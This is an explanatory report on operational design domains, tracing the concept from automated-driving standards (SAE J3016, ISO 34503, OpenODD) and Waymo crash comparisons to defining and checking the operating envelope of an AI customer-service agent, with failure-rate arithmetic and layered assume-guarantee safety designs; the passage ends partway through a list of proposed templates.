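# Operational design domains for AI agents: defining the conditions under which a risk claim holds

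## What an operational design domain is and why risk claims depend on it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. The term comes from automated driving. Suppose a company tests a driving system over many miles of highway in clear weather and finds that it keeps its lane, holds its distance and brakes in time. The company has evidence about how the system performs in those conditions, but very little about how the same software would perform on city streets in snow, where pedestrians step out between parked cars, lane markings disappear and the tyres grip less. A claim that the system is safe is therefore incomplete unless it states where and when.

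An organisation's AI agent may also receive requests that its tests did not cover. For example, a hypothetical online shop uses a customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200, and which receives 100,000 requests a month (all figures for the shop are illustrative). Tests on ordinary refund questions support a claim about how the agent handles those questions, but not about how it responds when a customer asks whether a recalled heater is safe to use. The operational design domain (ODD) of an AI agent is the set of users, requests, tasks, data, tools and conditions for which the organisation has approved it.

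### The definition and its origin

The engineering association SAE International gives the usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016. An ODD is the set of "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that runs only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

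J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the ODD separates the top two. A Level 4 system drives without human help only within its ODD, while a Level 5 system must do so in any conditions a typically skilled human driver could reasonably handle. By that standard, a company that releases an agent without stating its operating conditions is, intentionally or not, making something close to a Level 5 claim.

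The first edition of J3016, issued in 2014, used the phrase "driving mode" instead of "operational design domain" (ODD). SAE later dropped the phrase because it was imprecise and left out many relevant conditions. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry, traces the definition of an ODD to a 2016 version by the US Department of Transportation. That version described the domains in which an automated function "is designed to properly operate", and listed road types, speed range, weather and daylight among the constraints.

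In September 2016, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked manufacturers in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* to define an operational design domain (ODD) for each automated system on a vehicle. The policy counts a separate system for every ODD, so a car that can drive itself on freeways, drive itself within a bounded urban district and park itself has three systems. The manufacturer should show by testing that each system operates safely within its ODD and can reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop off the road, when it cannot continue.

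An ODD sets the scope of a safety claim, but the evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere. SAE International states that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance, so a manufacturer could declare a broad ODD and build a poor system for it.

There is a temptation to close this gap by writing safety into the definition, so that the ODD becomes the set of all situations the system can handle without unacceptable damage. DGITM considered that option and rejected it for two reasons:

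- Nobody could write such an ODD before finishing a detailed analysis of every scenario.
- A driver would have to know which hazards the system could manage, and would otherwise see it hand back control at unpredictable moments.

DGITM therefore kept hazards and the system's responses out of the ODD and described mainly the static surroundings and visibility, while admitting that some items, such as traffic density, are hard to classify. The shop's envelope likewise has to name conditions that someone can check before the agent answers. An envelope defined as "all requests the agent answers correctly" is true by construction but useless in practice, because no one can tell in advance which requests fall inside it.

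Whether a departure from an ODD's conditions counts as an exit can depend on how long it lasts, and the designers have to settle that in advance. SAE International gives the example of a highway driving feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature can continue by other means, such as using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

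### Four domains that are easy to confuse

Ali Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center, criticizes SAE's definition in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) for leaving words such as "operating condition" and "restriction" unexplained and for not relating the ODD to the wider world. He starts with the operational domain (OD), which covers the attributes of the surroundings in which vehicles move: terrain, infrastructure, weather, and traffic. The ODD is the subset of the OD within which engineers designed a particular vehicle to operate safely. He distinguishes the ODD from its specification, which is a finite list of statements that defines the subset, for example: motorways only, no pedestrians, and no more than 60 km/h.

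OpenODD, a machine-readable format that the standards association ASAM (2025) released that April, models the OD and the ODD together with a current operational domain (COD) and a target operational domain (TOD). The COD is the set of conditions that hold at the present moment. BSI (2023), the British standards body, reproduces the definition of the TOD from the international standard ISO 34503 as the real-world conditions that a system may experience during its deployment, some of which may lie outside its ODD.

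A toy model makes the relations exact. Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, takes two attributes: road type, with the values motorway, regional and rural, and time of day, with the values day and night. The OD then has six members, one for each pair, and a car on a regional road by day has the COD (regional, day). Now add two assumptions for illustration. The engineers designed the car only for motorways by day, and the operator wants to run a motorway service around the clock:

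- ODD = {(motorway, day)}
- TOD = {(motorway, day), (motorway, night)}

Before release, the operator checks whether the TOD lies wholly inside the ODD. Here it does not, because the TOD includes (motorway, night) and the ODD does not, so the operator must either extend the design and its evidence or shrink the service. During operation, the vehicle must repeatedly check whether the COD is in the ODD. This second check is necessary even if the first succeeds, because plans go wrong and conditions change on the road.

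| Term | What it covers | Toy driving model | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain (OD) | Everything the world can present | All six pairs | Anything anyone might type into the chat window |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | What the designers built for | Motorway by day | Signed-in customers, their own orders, refunds of up to $200 |
| Current operational domain (COD) | What holds now | Regional road by day | This customer, this order, this message |
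| Target operational domain (TOD) | What the deployer wants to serve | Motorway by day and night | Everything the shop hopes to hand over, perhaps lost gift cards too |

People confuse these terms in practice. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a public taxonomy for connected and automated mobility, lists the current and the target operational domain as synonyms of the ODD. If the target is the design domain by definition, every deployment plan fits its own design limits, and (motorway, night) is no longer recorded as a gap even though no one has tested it.

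The shop example also shows an ambiguity in the TOD, which could mean either the conditions the deployer intends or the conditions the agent will actually meet. This matters less on roads, because an operator who picks a motorway largely settles which conditions the vehicle will meet there. In a shop's chat window, the two can differ much more easily, because customers will type whatever they like even if the shop opened it only for refund questions.

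### AI agents, their tools and the acceptance of risk

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open an order or move money. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself.

A customer of the shop might write that a jacket arrived with a torn sleeve and ask for a refund. Ordinary software passes this message to the model, along with the shop's instructions and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a request to call the order-lookup tool with an order number. The software runs the lookup and returns the result as more text: one jacket, $80, delivered on Tuesday. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool, the software executes it, and the model writes a reply to the customer. At each step,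 the model's output depends on everything that came before, including the customer's wording.

Tools change the consequences of an error. If a model without tools misstates the refund policy, the customer gets false information, which can be harmful in itself, but an agent with a refund tool that makes the same mistake may already have sent the money. Tools that only read data also carry risks, since a lookup on the wrong order can disclose a stranger's address.

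Someone has to decide whether the shop can accept this. The terms for that decision come from safety engineering, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) sets them out for AI. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the agent paying a refund to someone who never bought the item. Risk combines the hazard's probability with the severity of its effects. Engineers in safety-critical fields determine how much risk is tolerable and add safety functions where a hazard's risk exceeds that level. Some risk always remains. Risk acceptance is the decision to run the system with that remaining risk, and the approver is the person or body that makes the decision for the organisation.

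The approver at the shop knows the most a wrong refund can lose in money, because a working limit on the refund tool caps each one at $200. Probability is harder to estimate. The number of the 100,000 monthly requests that end in a wrong refund depends on what those requests are, and an estimate from one mix of requests may not hold for another. Khlaaf adds that machine learning failures are novel and non-deterministic, and that engineers cannot quantify them as they do failures in control and instrumentation systems. The less certain an estimate is, the more reason the approver has to insist on knowing the conditions under which it was made.

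### Khlaaf's argument for general-purpose models

Heidy Khlaaf wrote her paper for Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that published it on 7 March 2023. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026, so readers who find it there could mistake it for recent work. She had GPT-3, Claude, LaMDA, Bard and Stable Diffusion in mind, and was mostly concerned with models that produce text or images.

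Khlaaf's argument for applying the ODD to general-purpose models starts from the definition of risk. Risk combines the probability and severity of a hazard, and both depend on the application. A weakness in an image classifier that is only a nuisance in a photo album can be dangerous in a clinic. One of her worked hazards is a skin-cancer classifier that performs worse on darker skin because its training data represented some groups poorly, and so misses malignant growths. A general-purpose model has no stated application, and its possible uses and hazards are too many to work through, so Khlaaf concludes that evaluating the model's risk as such is "intractable". In her account, most audits of algorithms avoid this problem by measuring general properties without defining an operational envelope. She proposes defining the envelope first, using a taxonomy of categories such as application and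 users, and then assessing each intended use separately.

Her precedent is aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle across all domains, so she sees no reason for AI assurance to wait until someone can evaluate a general model on every conceivable task. In the shop example, this means approving the customer-service agent, with its instructions, two tools and refund limit. The language model inside it may also power a tutoring service and a legal search engine, but approval of the shop's agent would not cover either. NHTSA's practice of counting one system per ODD leads to the same conclusion.

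Khlaaf's position paper gives example entries for a hazard analysis, but it does not take a deployed system through the whole procedure, and it leaves estimating likelihoods outside its scope. Its claim of intractability looks sound if read narrowly, as a claim about determining the risk of a deployment. Tests of a model's general properties can still reveal hazards that matter to anyone building an agent, such as a tendency to invent facts under pressure. They cannot establish the risk of a deployment, because they do not specify who asks for what or what happens to the answer. Newer models have, if anything, strengthened the argument, because a more capable model has more possible uses and tools expand what it can do in each one.

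A system can stay inside its envelope and still be unsafe. Khlaaf distinguishes between a system that meets its requirements and one that is safe. For a vehicle, a requirement may be to take the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. Similarly, the shop's agent could stay inside its envelope all month and follow the refund policy exactly, while steadily paying refunds to people who have learned which complaints are never checked under the policy. The shop has to assess this risk as part of the agent's operation within the envelope.

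### What does not carry over directly

The ODD works for vehicles partly because its terms refer to things that instruments can measure. A vehicle can get the road type from a map, the time from a clock and the presence of rain from a sensor. DGITM requires the descriptors to be measurable and observable by the system or, failing that, by external arrangements. ASAM asks that the attributes in an OpenODD specification be measurable and verifiable.

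Part of the shop's envelope passes this test. Software can check whether the customer has signed in, whether the order belongs to that account and whether the refund exceeds $200. But suppose a signed-in customer writes: "My sister's parcel never came, can you do for her what you did for me?" No sensor can measure whether that request is in scope, so a person or a program has to interpret it, and two careful people might disagree.

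Vehicle sensors make mistakes too, and DGITM concedes that recognition suffers in fog, rain and poor light. But even when a camera fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, there is a fact about whether the pedestrian is on the road. With the sister's parcel there may be no such fact yet, because the shop never decided whether a customer can ask on a relative's behalf. The shop can enforce the $200 limit to the cent, but it has to work out what it meant by "their own orders" before it can enforce that condition.

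## How requests outside the envelope enter the total risk

Suppose the shop's tests support the claim that its agent fails on 0.1% of the requests inside its operating envelope. An approver who accepts the agent on that basis also accepts the risk from requests outside the envelope, because customers will send them and the agent will answer some of them. The approver therefore needs to know how often requests fall outside the envelope, how many of those the agent answers anyway, and how often it fails when it does.

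### Counting the failures

Suppose the shop puts a detector in front of the agent. This software screens each request and sends any it classifies as outside the envelope to a fallback, such as a member of staff. The shop receives N requests a month, and a fraction s of them fall outside the envelope (the outside share). The detector misses a fraction m of the outside requests (the miss rate) and wrongly diverts a fraction a of the inside ones (the false-alarm rate). Of the requests the agent handles, it fails on a fraction p_in of those inside the envelope and a fraction p_out of those outside.

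- N(1 − s) requests lie inside the envelope. After false alarms, the agent handles N(1 − s)(1 − a) of them and fails on N(1 − s)(1 − a)p_in.
- N·s requests lie outside. The detector misses N·s·m of them, and the agent fails on N·s·m·p_out.

Adding these two products to the failures that occur in fallback gives the total:

Expected failures = N[(1 − s)(1 − a)p_in + s·m·p_out] + failures in fallback

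The illustrative values for the shop are N = 100,000, s = 3%, a = 5%, m = 20%, p_in = 0.1% and p_out = 10%.

| Requests in a month | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, handled by the agent | 92,150 | 0.1% | 92 |
| Outside, missed and handled by the agent | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Inside, diverted by mistake | 4,850 | Depends on the fallback | Not yet counted |
| Outside, diverted correctly | 2,400 | Depends on the fallback | Not yet counted |

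The agent causes about 152 failures a month. Outside requests make up 3% of the traffic and cause about 40% of those failures, not counting any that occur in fallback. If the shop improved the agent until it never failed inside the envelope, 60 failures a month would remain. If the share of outside requests doubled to 6%, perhaps because the shop started selling a product that raises unfamiliar questions, the total would rise to about 209, with 120 of them outside. This would happen with no change to the agent or its excellent test results. A low failure rate inside the envelope is therefore necessary for acceptance, but not sufficient.

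The fallback needs the same scrutiny because it can also fail. Without a detector, the agent would handle every request and fail about 397 times, 300 of them outside the envelope. The detector prevents about 245 of those failures by diverting 7,250 requests, two-thirds of which the agent was approved to handle. If the staff who receive the diverted requests get 3.4% of them wrong, they add about 245 failures, which cancels the detector's benefit.

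Both failure rates must apply to the requests that get past the detector. Outside requests that slip through probably look more like ordinary requests than the ones the detector catches, and the agent may do better or worse on them than on outside requests in general. If the same language model powers both the detector and the agent, a message that confuses one may well confuse the other, which would raise p_out. Estimating each rate is a matter for testing.

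Some unusual requests belong in the inside term. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, even if the training images contained too few examples for the model to learn it. Errors on the rare European sign raise p_in. Similarly, the shop might approve refunds on orders paid partly with a gift card and then find that the agent handles them badly.

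The formula counts failures without weighing their severity. A $30 refund to the wrong customer and a false assurance that a recalled heater is safe each add one to the total. If an outside failure does on average five times as much harm as an inside one, outside requests account for 40% of the failures but about three-quarters of the expected harm. The $200 limit caps the loss from a single refund, but no such limit applies to the harm from bad advice about a heater. An approver should look at the worst outcomes separately, since an average can hide one that the shop would never accept.

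The formula also assumes that s is a frequency the shop can estimate from past months. This assumption does not hold for adversarial users, who choose their requests to cause failures.

### How driving compares like with like

In automated driving, researchers deal with the dependence on conditions by comparing robotaxis, or driverless taxis, with human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same places. Waymo, which runs the largest such service for which mileage is public, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its latest comparison gives these rates of crashes in which anyone was reported injured, per million miles:

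| Location | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Matching the benchmark to the city matters because the human rate of injury crashes per mile is more than three times as high in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate with the Phoenix benchmark would shrink the reduction from 90% to about 66%.

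To build the benchmark, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own vehicles drive most. It also scales up the human injury figure, because a federal estimate suggests that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of its cities has much snow, so the comparison gives no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo also says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

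Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each Waymo incident and kept those where they judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The researchers excluded freeways from the human figures because freeways were outside Waymo's ODD at the time. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was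 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

Both comparisons find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ greatly. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's rate is still well below the lower benchmark, at 0.31 injury crashes per million miles by Teoh and colleagues' count. But researchers have to judge what counts as "the same roads and conditions", and the size of a claimed reduction depends on that judgement.

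Another objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure. In the independent study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from all reporting companies and found that 28% of the more serious ones injured someone, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised their share to 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its vehicles' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large. This is fairly persuasive evidence that Waymo crashes less, but weaker evidence that riding in a Waymo is safer by the same margin.

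Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the vehicles travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. That restriction is an objection only when someone extends a claim about those roads to driving in general. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a deployment "safe". Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It does not use the comparison with human drivers for this decision.

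Insurers have to decide how much of the result carries over to the next city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies credibility theory, which takes a weighted average of a city's own record and the record of all cities together, with more weight on the city's own record as its exposure grows. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Jang found weights on the city's own record between 0.12 and 0.46, so every city's estimate relied mainly on the pooled record. A new software release complicates this because it changes the driver whose record the insurer is using.

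The shop can use the same method. A fair human benchmark for its agent is the staff's error rate on the same kinds of requests, weighted in the same proportions. The staff's overall error rate would make the agent look too good by comparison, because once the agent is running, staff receive the requests that the detector diverts, and these are likely to be harder.

Waymo's crash figures cover all its driverless miles, so they would include a crash after an unnoticed departure from the ODD. The shop's 0.1%, however, covers only requests inside the envelope. To get a comparable figure, the shop has to add the 60 failures outside the envelope and any failures in fallback.

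### Assume-guarantee contracts

The failure formula treats the agent as a single component with two failure rates. To find out which safeguard failed, engineers can divide the system into components and write an assume-guarantee contract for each. The contract states what the component needs (its assumption) and what it provides if that assumption holds (its guarantee). A probabilistic contract also states how likely the component is to deliver its guarantee when the assumption holds. Engineers chain contracts by making each component's guarantee satisfy the next one's assumption.

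Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose such a chain for agents in their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their running example is a service robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

- The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request. Before the robot observes its surroundings, this layer checks the plan against the instruction, the home's policies and ethical limits, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. It guarantees an authorised plan.
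- The operational layer assumes an authorised plan and uses sensor data to check whether current conditions are within the ODD. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so it blocks that visit. It guarantees that the robot stays within the ODD.
- The functional layer assumes that the robot is within the ODD and controls its movement from moment to moment. When a resident steps into the corridor, the robot stops. This layer guarantees that the robot does not collide with anyone and keeps its force within limits, or else corrects itself or stops safely.

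In this scheme, the ODD is a certified subset of the states the agent could reach. It covers physical layout, sensing, context, who has authority and what social norms apply. For example, a robot may be able to cross a hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. The shop's agent has no body, so its envelope consists mostly of authority and context.

Within the ODD, the operational layer also sets what Bensalem and colleagues call an autonomy envelope (L, Π, H), where L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. The autonomy envelope determines how freely the agent may act when the operating envelope allows it to act at all. For example, if the shop's payment system became unreliable, the operational layer could remove the refund tool from Π, leave order lookup available, and shorten H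 so that a person reviews each case sooner.

The probability that all three guarantees hold is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_U is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user layer's does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, Bensalem and colleagues get a product of 0.857. If failing sensors reduce p_O|U to 0.783, the product falls to 0.714, and raising either of the other factors to 0.99 does not bring it back to 0.857.

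The multiplication is a basic rule of probability that holds for any three events. The architecture adds a way to measure each factor separately. A missed exit breaks the operational guarantee whether or not it does harm, so all 600 missed requests at the shop would count as breaches, although only 60 end in failure. The guarantee is stricter than the failure formula because nothing downstream is guaranteed once the agent is outside its ODD. The formula instead uses p_out, an estimate of how often requests fail there.

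The paper's second formula, which adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, gives an upper bound on safety, not the lower bound the paper claims. In the worked example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same rates gives 0.826. That exact figure also conflicts with the 0.857, because the joint failure rates in one calculation do not match the conditional probabilities in the other. These errors do not affect the product rule, but they are a reason not to quote 0.857 as a measured level of safety.

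The authors acknowledge that the probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, which breaks the independence that standard statistical bounds require, and layers that share a language model may fail together. After a model update, the contracts carry over but the probabilities need new estimates.

### Are three layers really the minimum?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages. Their proof depends on when information becomes available. The instruction and the policies are available before the agent observes the world, the state of the world only after it observes, and the course of the action only while it acts. They also require someone to certify authorisation before execution begins, because physical actions are generally irreversible. They then merge the stages in pairs and argue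 that each merger either violates a requirement or recreates the three stages inside one component.

That last clause makes the claim hard to refute. A single component that performs all three checks in order counts as three layers with hidden boundaries. The result is therefore about how many distinct checks a system needs, and it follows largely from defining safety as three properties that can first be checked at different times. The paper accepts that designers may split the layers further, and it suggests a fourth layer for systems in which agents send each other messages.

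Some of the premises are weaker for a purely digital agent. The shop can take back a draft reply or a change to an internal note, so checking those afterwards may be enough. It cannot reliably take back a refund once the customer has spent it, or a stranger's address once the agent has disclosed it. The argument for checking authority in advance therefore applies only to some tools. Even a lookup needs an advance check if the result could expose private data.

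The boundary between the operational and functional layers is even weaker. After the check, a robot cannot prevent a corridor from changing while it crosses. But a refund tool can lock the order record, confirm that the order belongs to this customer and has not already been refunded, pay the money and release the record in a single transaction, so the check and the action use the same state. The proof also assumes that the functional guarantee sometimes fails even when the world is within the ODD. For a single refund made this way, the probability of such a failure could be close to zero, so the third layer would add almost nothing.

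Monitoring during the run matters more when the agent takes many steps. Ten refunds of $180 may each pass every check but together form a pattern that the shop would want to stop, and that pattern appears only during the run. A digital agent with long tasks therefore needs something like a functional layer that tracks totals and sequences instead of speed and force. An agent that makes one refund per conversation could rely on a check of its authority beforehand and a transaction that verifies the order when it pays.

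The minimum of three does not apply generally, but the objection to relying on a single filter does. A filter that reads only the customer's message cannot determine whether the shop has already refunded the order, because that fact is in the order database. Bensalem and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and the agents scored much lower on behaviour than on content. They concede that this result is consistent with their argument but does not prove it, since the benchmark did not compare layered designs with single-layer ones.

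## Writing the envelope down

The shop's outside share is the 3% of requests that fall beyond the envelope's boundary. This share, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate all depend on where the boundary is, so two people who place it differently will get different figures. Before anyone can estimate these rates, the shop needs a written envelope that its engineers, support staff and approver all interpret the same way.

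### The drafting procedure

The procedure below uses the shop as its example and follows the order of steps in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that deploy agents.

1. **State the purpose.** Write a sentence or two on what the agent does and for whom, which is close to what EU law calls a system's "intended purpose". The shop's agent answers signed-in customers' questions about their orders and settles refund claims of up to $200.
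2. **List what the agent will deal with.** The list covers users, tasks, data, tools, languages and jurisdictions. Past requests are a better source than a planning meeting, because they include things nobody would think to propose.
3. **Mark each item permitted, conditional or prohibited.** A conditional item is one the agent may act on only when a stated condition holds, such as a photo of the damage or a staff member's approval.
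4. **Name the owner.** The World Economic Forum separates a deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, from a risk owner, who accepts the risk. The shop's deployment owner has to decide whether a customer may claim for a sister's parcel.
5. **Attach a check to each limit, and a response for when the check fails.** The playbook treats the design of controls as complete only when every limit on the agent's authority has a technical enforcement point.

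At the last step, the drafter often has to return to the third, because a limit that nobody knows how to check is usually too vague. The shop can then rewrite the limit or take the task away from the agent. Some tasks do not need an agent. The World Economic Forum recommends agents where an organisation can define success without specifying every step, and ordinary automation where the steps are fixed. A tracking page can answer "Where is my parcel?" without a language model, and each task the shop moves to such a page makes the envelope shorter.

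Automated-driving engineers work in a similar order. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) asks manufacturers to identify the road network, describe its fixed features, add the operational constraints within it, and finally write a narrative description of the whole.

### How driving standards structure an ODD

The international standard for describing an ODD, ISO 34503, arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy. ISO (2023) puts three branches at the top:

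- **Scenery** covers everything that stays in place: zones, the drivable area, junctions and road structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery even though they change.
- **Environmental conditions** cover weather, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** cover other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each branch divides further. The drivable area has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface, and the weather has temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. Whoever writes an ODD chooses how much detail to include. A city council buying a shuttle service may need less than the manufacturer that has to argue the shuttle is safe. But a high-level term includes the predefined attributes beneath it, so a manufacturer that writes only "junctions" has included roundabouts.

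ISO requires objective boundaries, but its standard does not cover how to monitor the attributes during operation, so the shop has to add those checks itself. It also has to build its own hierarchy, because most of ISO's detail concerns scenery and dynamic elements have only two subdivisions. An agent's "scenery" is a few tools and databases. Nearly all the variety comes from people and what they ask for, so the difficulty will be in the branch for dynamic elements.

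A program can check parts of the document before anyone uses it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents ISO's hierarchy as a template in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. The template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for which side of the road traffic uses, so whoever fills it in has to choose one. In a test with a maximum speed limit of 30, the program rejected a file that gave 31 and reported the line at fault. A similar template at the shop would catch a refund limit of $2,000 typed instead of $200.

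Skoglund and colleagues judged that their template fully met five of their own eight criteria and partly met the other three. The weaker points included readability for human reviewers and traceability, because Pkl has no built-in version history and somebody has to translate the standard's meaning into code carefully. A file can also pass every check and still be wrong. If the shop typed $20 instead of $200, the value would be within range, but staff would receive most of the refund claims the agent was meant to settle.

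### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

The drafter also has to decide how to treat anything the envelope does not mention. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, which preceded the OpenODD format, distinguishes two approaches. A permissive definition allows every condition on the underlying list of attributes that its author did not exclude, while a restrictive definition allows only the conditions its author included. The danger of a permissive definition is that its author may forget a limit. In ASAM's example, a permissive ODD that does not limit lane width may include lanes only 1.5 metres wide, which an ordinary car is unlikely to manage.

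The main argument for a restrictive envelope is that its omissions do less harm. If the shop forgets to mention exchanges, a customer who wants one waits for a member of staff. Under a permissive envelope, the agent would attempt an exchange that no one had tested. But a restrictive envelope leaves staff to handle everything the drafter overlooked, and the shop has to keep extending the list as its business changes.

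A permissive approach works better where the variety is harmless and too large to list. Nobody could write down every way a customer might word a refund claim, and an envelope that allowed only approved phrasings would exclude most customers. ASAM wants its language to support both approaches, with explicit inclusions, exclusions and exceptions. The shop can use both by being restrictive about tasks, tools, data and payments, and permissive about wording and tone.

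Explicit prohibitions are still useful in a restrictive envelope. A question about a lost gift card is merely unlisted, so it goes to staff, who may later suggest adding it to the envelope. The question about the recalled heater is prohibited because a wrong answer could injure someone, and the shop will want a specific response to it.

However, the restrictive default protects the shop only for attributes that someone thought to list. If the envelope has entries for the order and the amount but none for where the money goes, a request to send an $80 refund to a different bank card meets every condition in the document. In discussing completeness, ASAM likewise says that an author can assign every listed attribute to one side of the boundary or the other, but can never make the list exhaustive.

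### Why the list stays incomplete

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) compiled the factors they had found relevant while working on autonomous vehicle projects. They started from the US road-safety agency's short list, which named road types, geography, speed and weather and ended with "other domain constraints". They found that these other constraints were numerous and hard to think of without experience.

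Their own list of ODD factors has eight groups, including terrain, weather, infrastructure, social norms on the road, regional differences in signs, communication links, the freshness of map data, and how often rare conditions occur. They add three more dimensions: the objects and events a vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may develop. The entries include funeral processions, street dining, and insects smashed on a sensor.

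Developers generally have to deal with combinations of factors from all four dimensions. For each combination, Koopman and Fratrik say developers can either declare it outside the intended operation or make sure the system handles it. Calling a combination unlikely is not enough without a rigorous justification, because a large fleet will often meet unlikely situations. Likewise, a combination that turns up in one request in 10,000 will reach the shop's agent about ten times a month.

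This is why Koopman, announcing the paper, wrote that validation needs far more than "geo-fencing", or confining a vehicle to a mapped area. Restricting a vehicle to one district fixes the road layout and removes regional differences in signs, but the vehicle can still encounter rain, lane closures, children running into the road and dirty sensors, in any combination.

Suppose the shop's refund claims involve three reasons, four payment methods, three delivery states and three conditions of the payment system. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Accepting only one payment method reduces them to 27, but serving customers in only one country may leave all 108. A limit makes validation easier to the extent that it removes values from these factors, and a geographical limit may remove very few. Koopman and Fratrik note that many vehicles will not have to deal with every item on their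 lists if they can adopt limited ODDs.

They call their list "almost certainly incomplete" and add that getting every item right would still not establish safety, because factors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. ISO likewise accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it asks for both an objective boundary and a fallback. The list only helps engineers avoid overlooking problems that somebody has already found. After each surprise in use, the shop's owner should therefore ask whether the envelope lacks an attribute, as it did with the refund sent to a different card.

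### Templates proposed for AI

Methods for writing ODDs are immature even in driving, where the mapping study *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025) found many open challenges and few established methods. For AI, drafters can choose among several proposed templates, which help organisations do different things.

Khlaaf proposes five categories for an AI system's ODD:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as health, finance or law.
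- **Users:** the people who use the system, build it, label its data or appear in that data. This category also lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", including one called "warm body".
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as training data, source code or an interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** attributes such as age, disability, language and race.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, including data, money, computing resources and staff.

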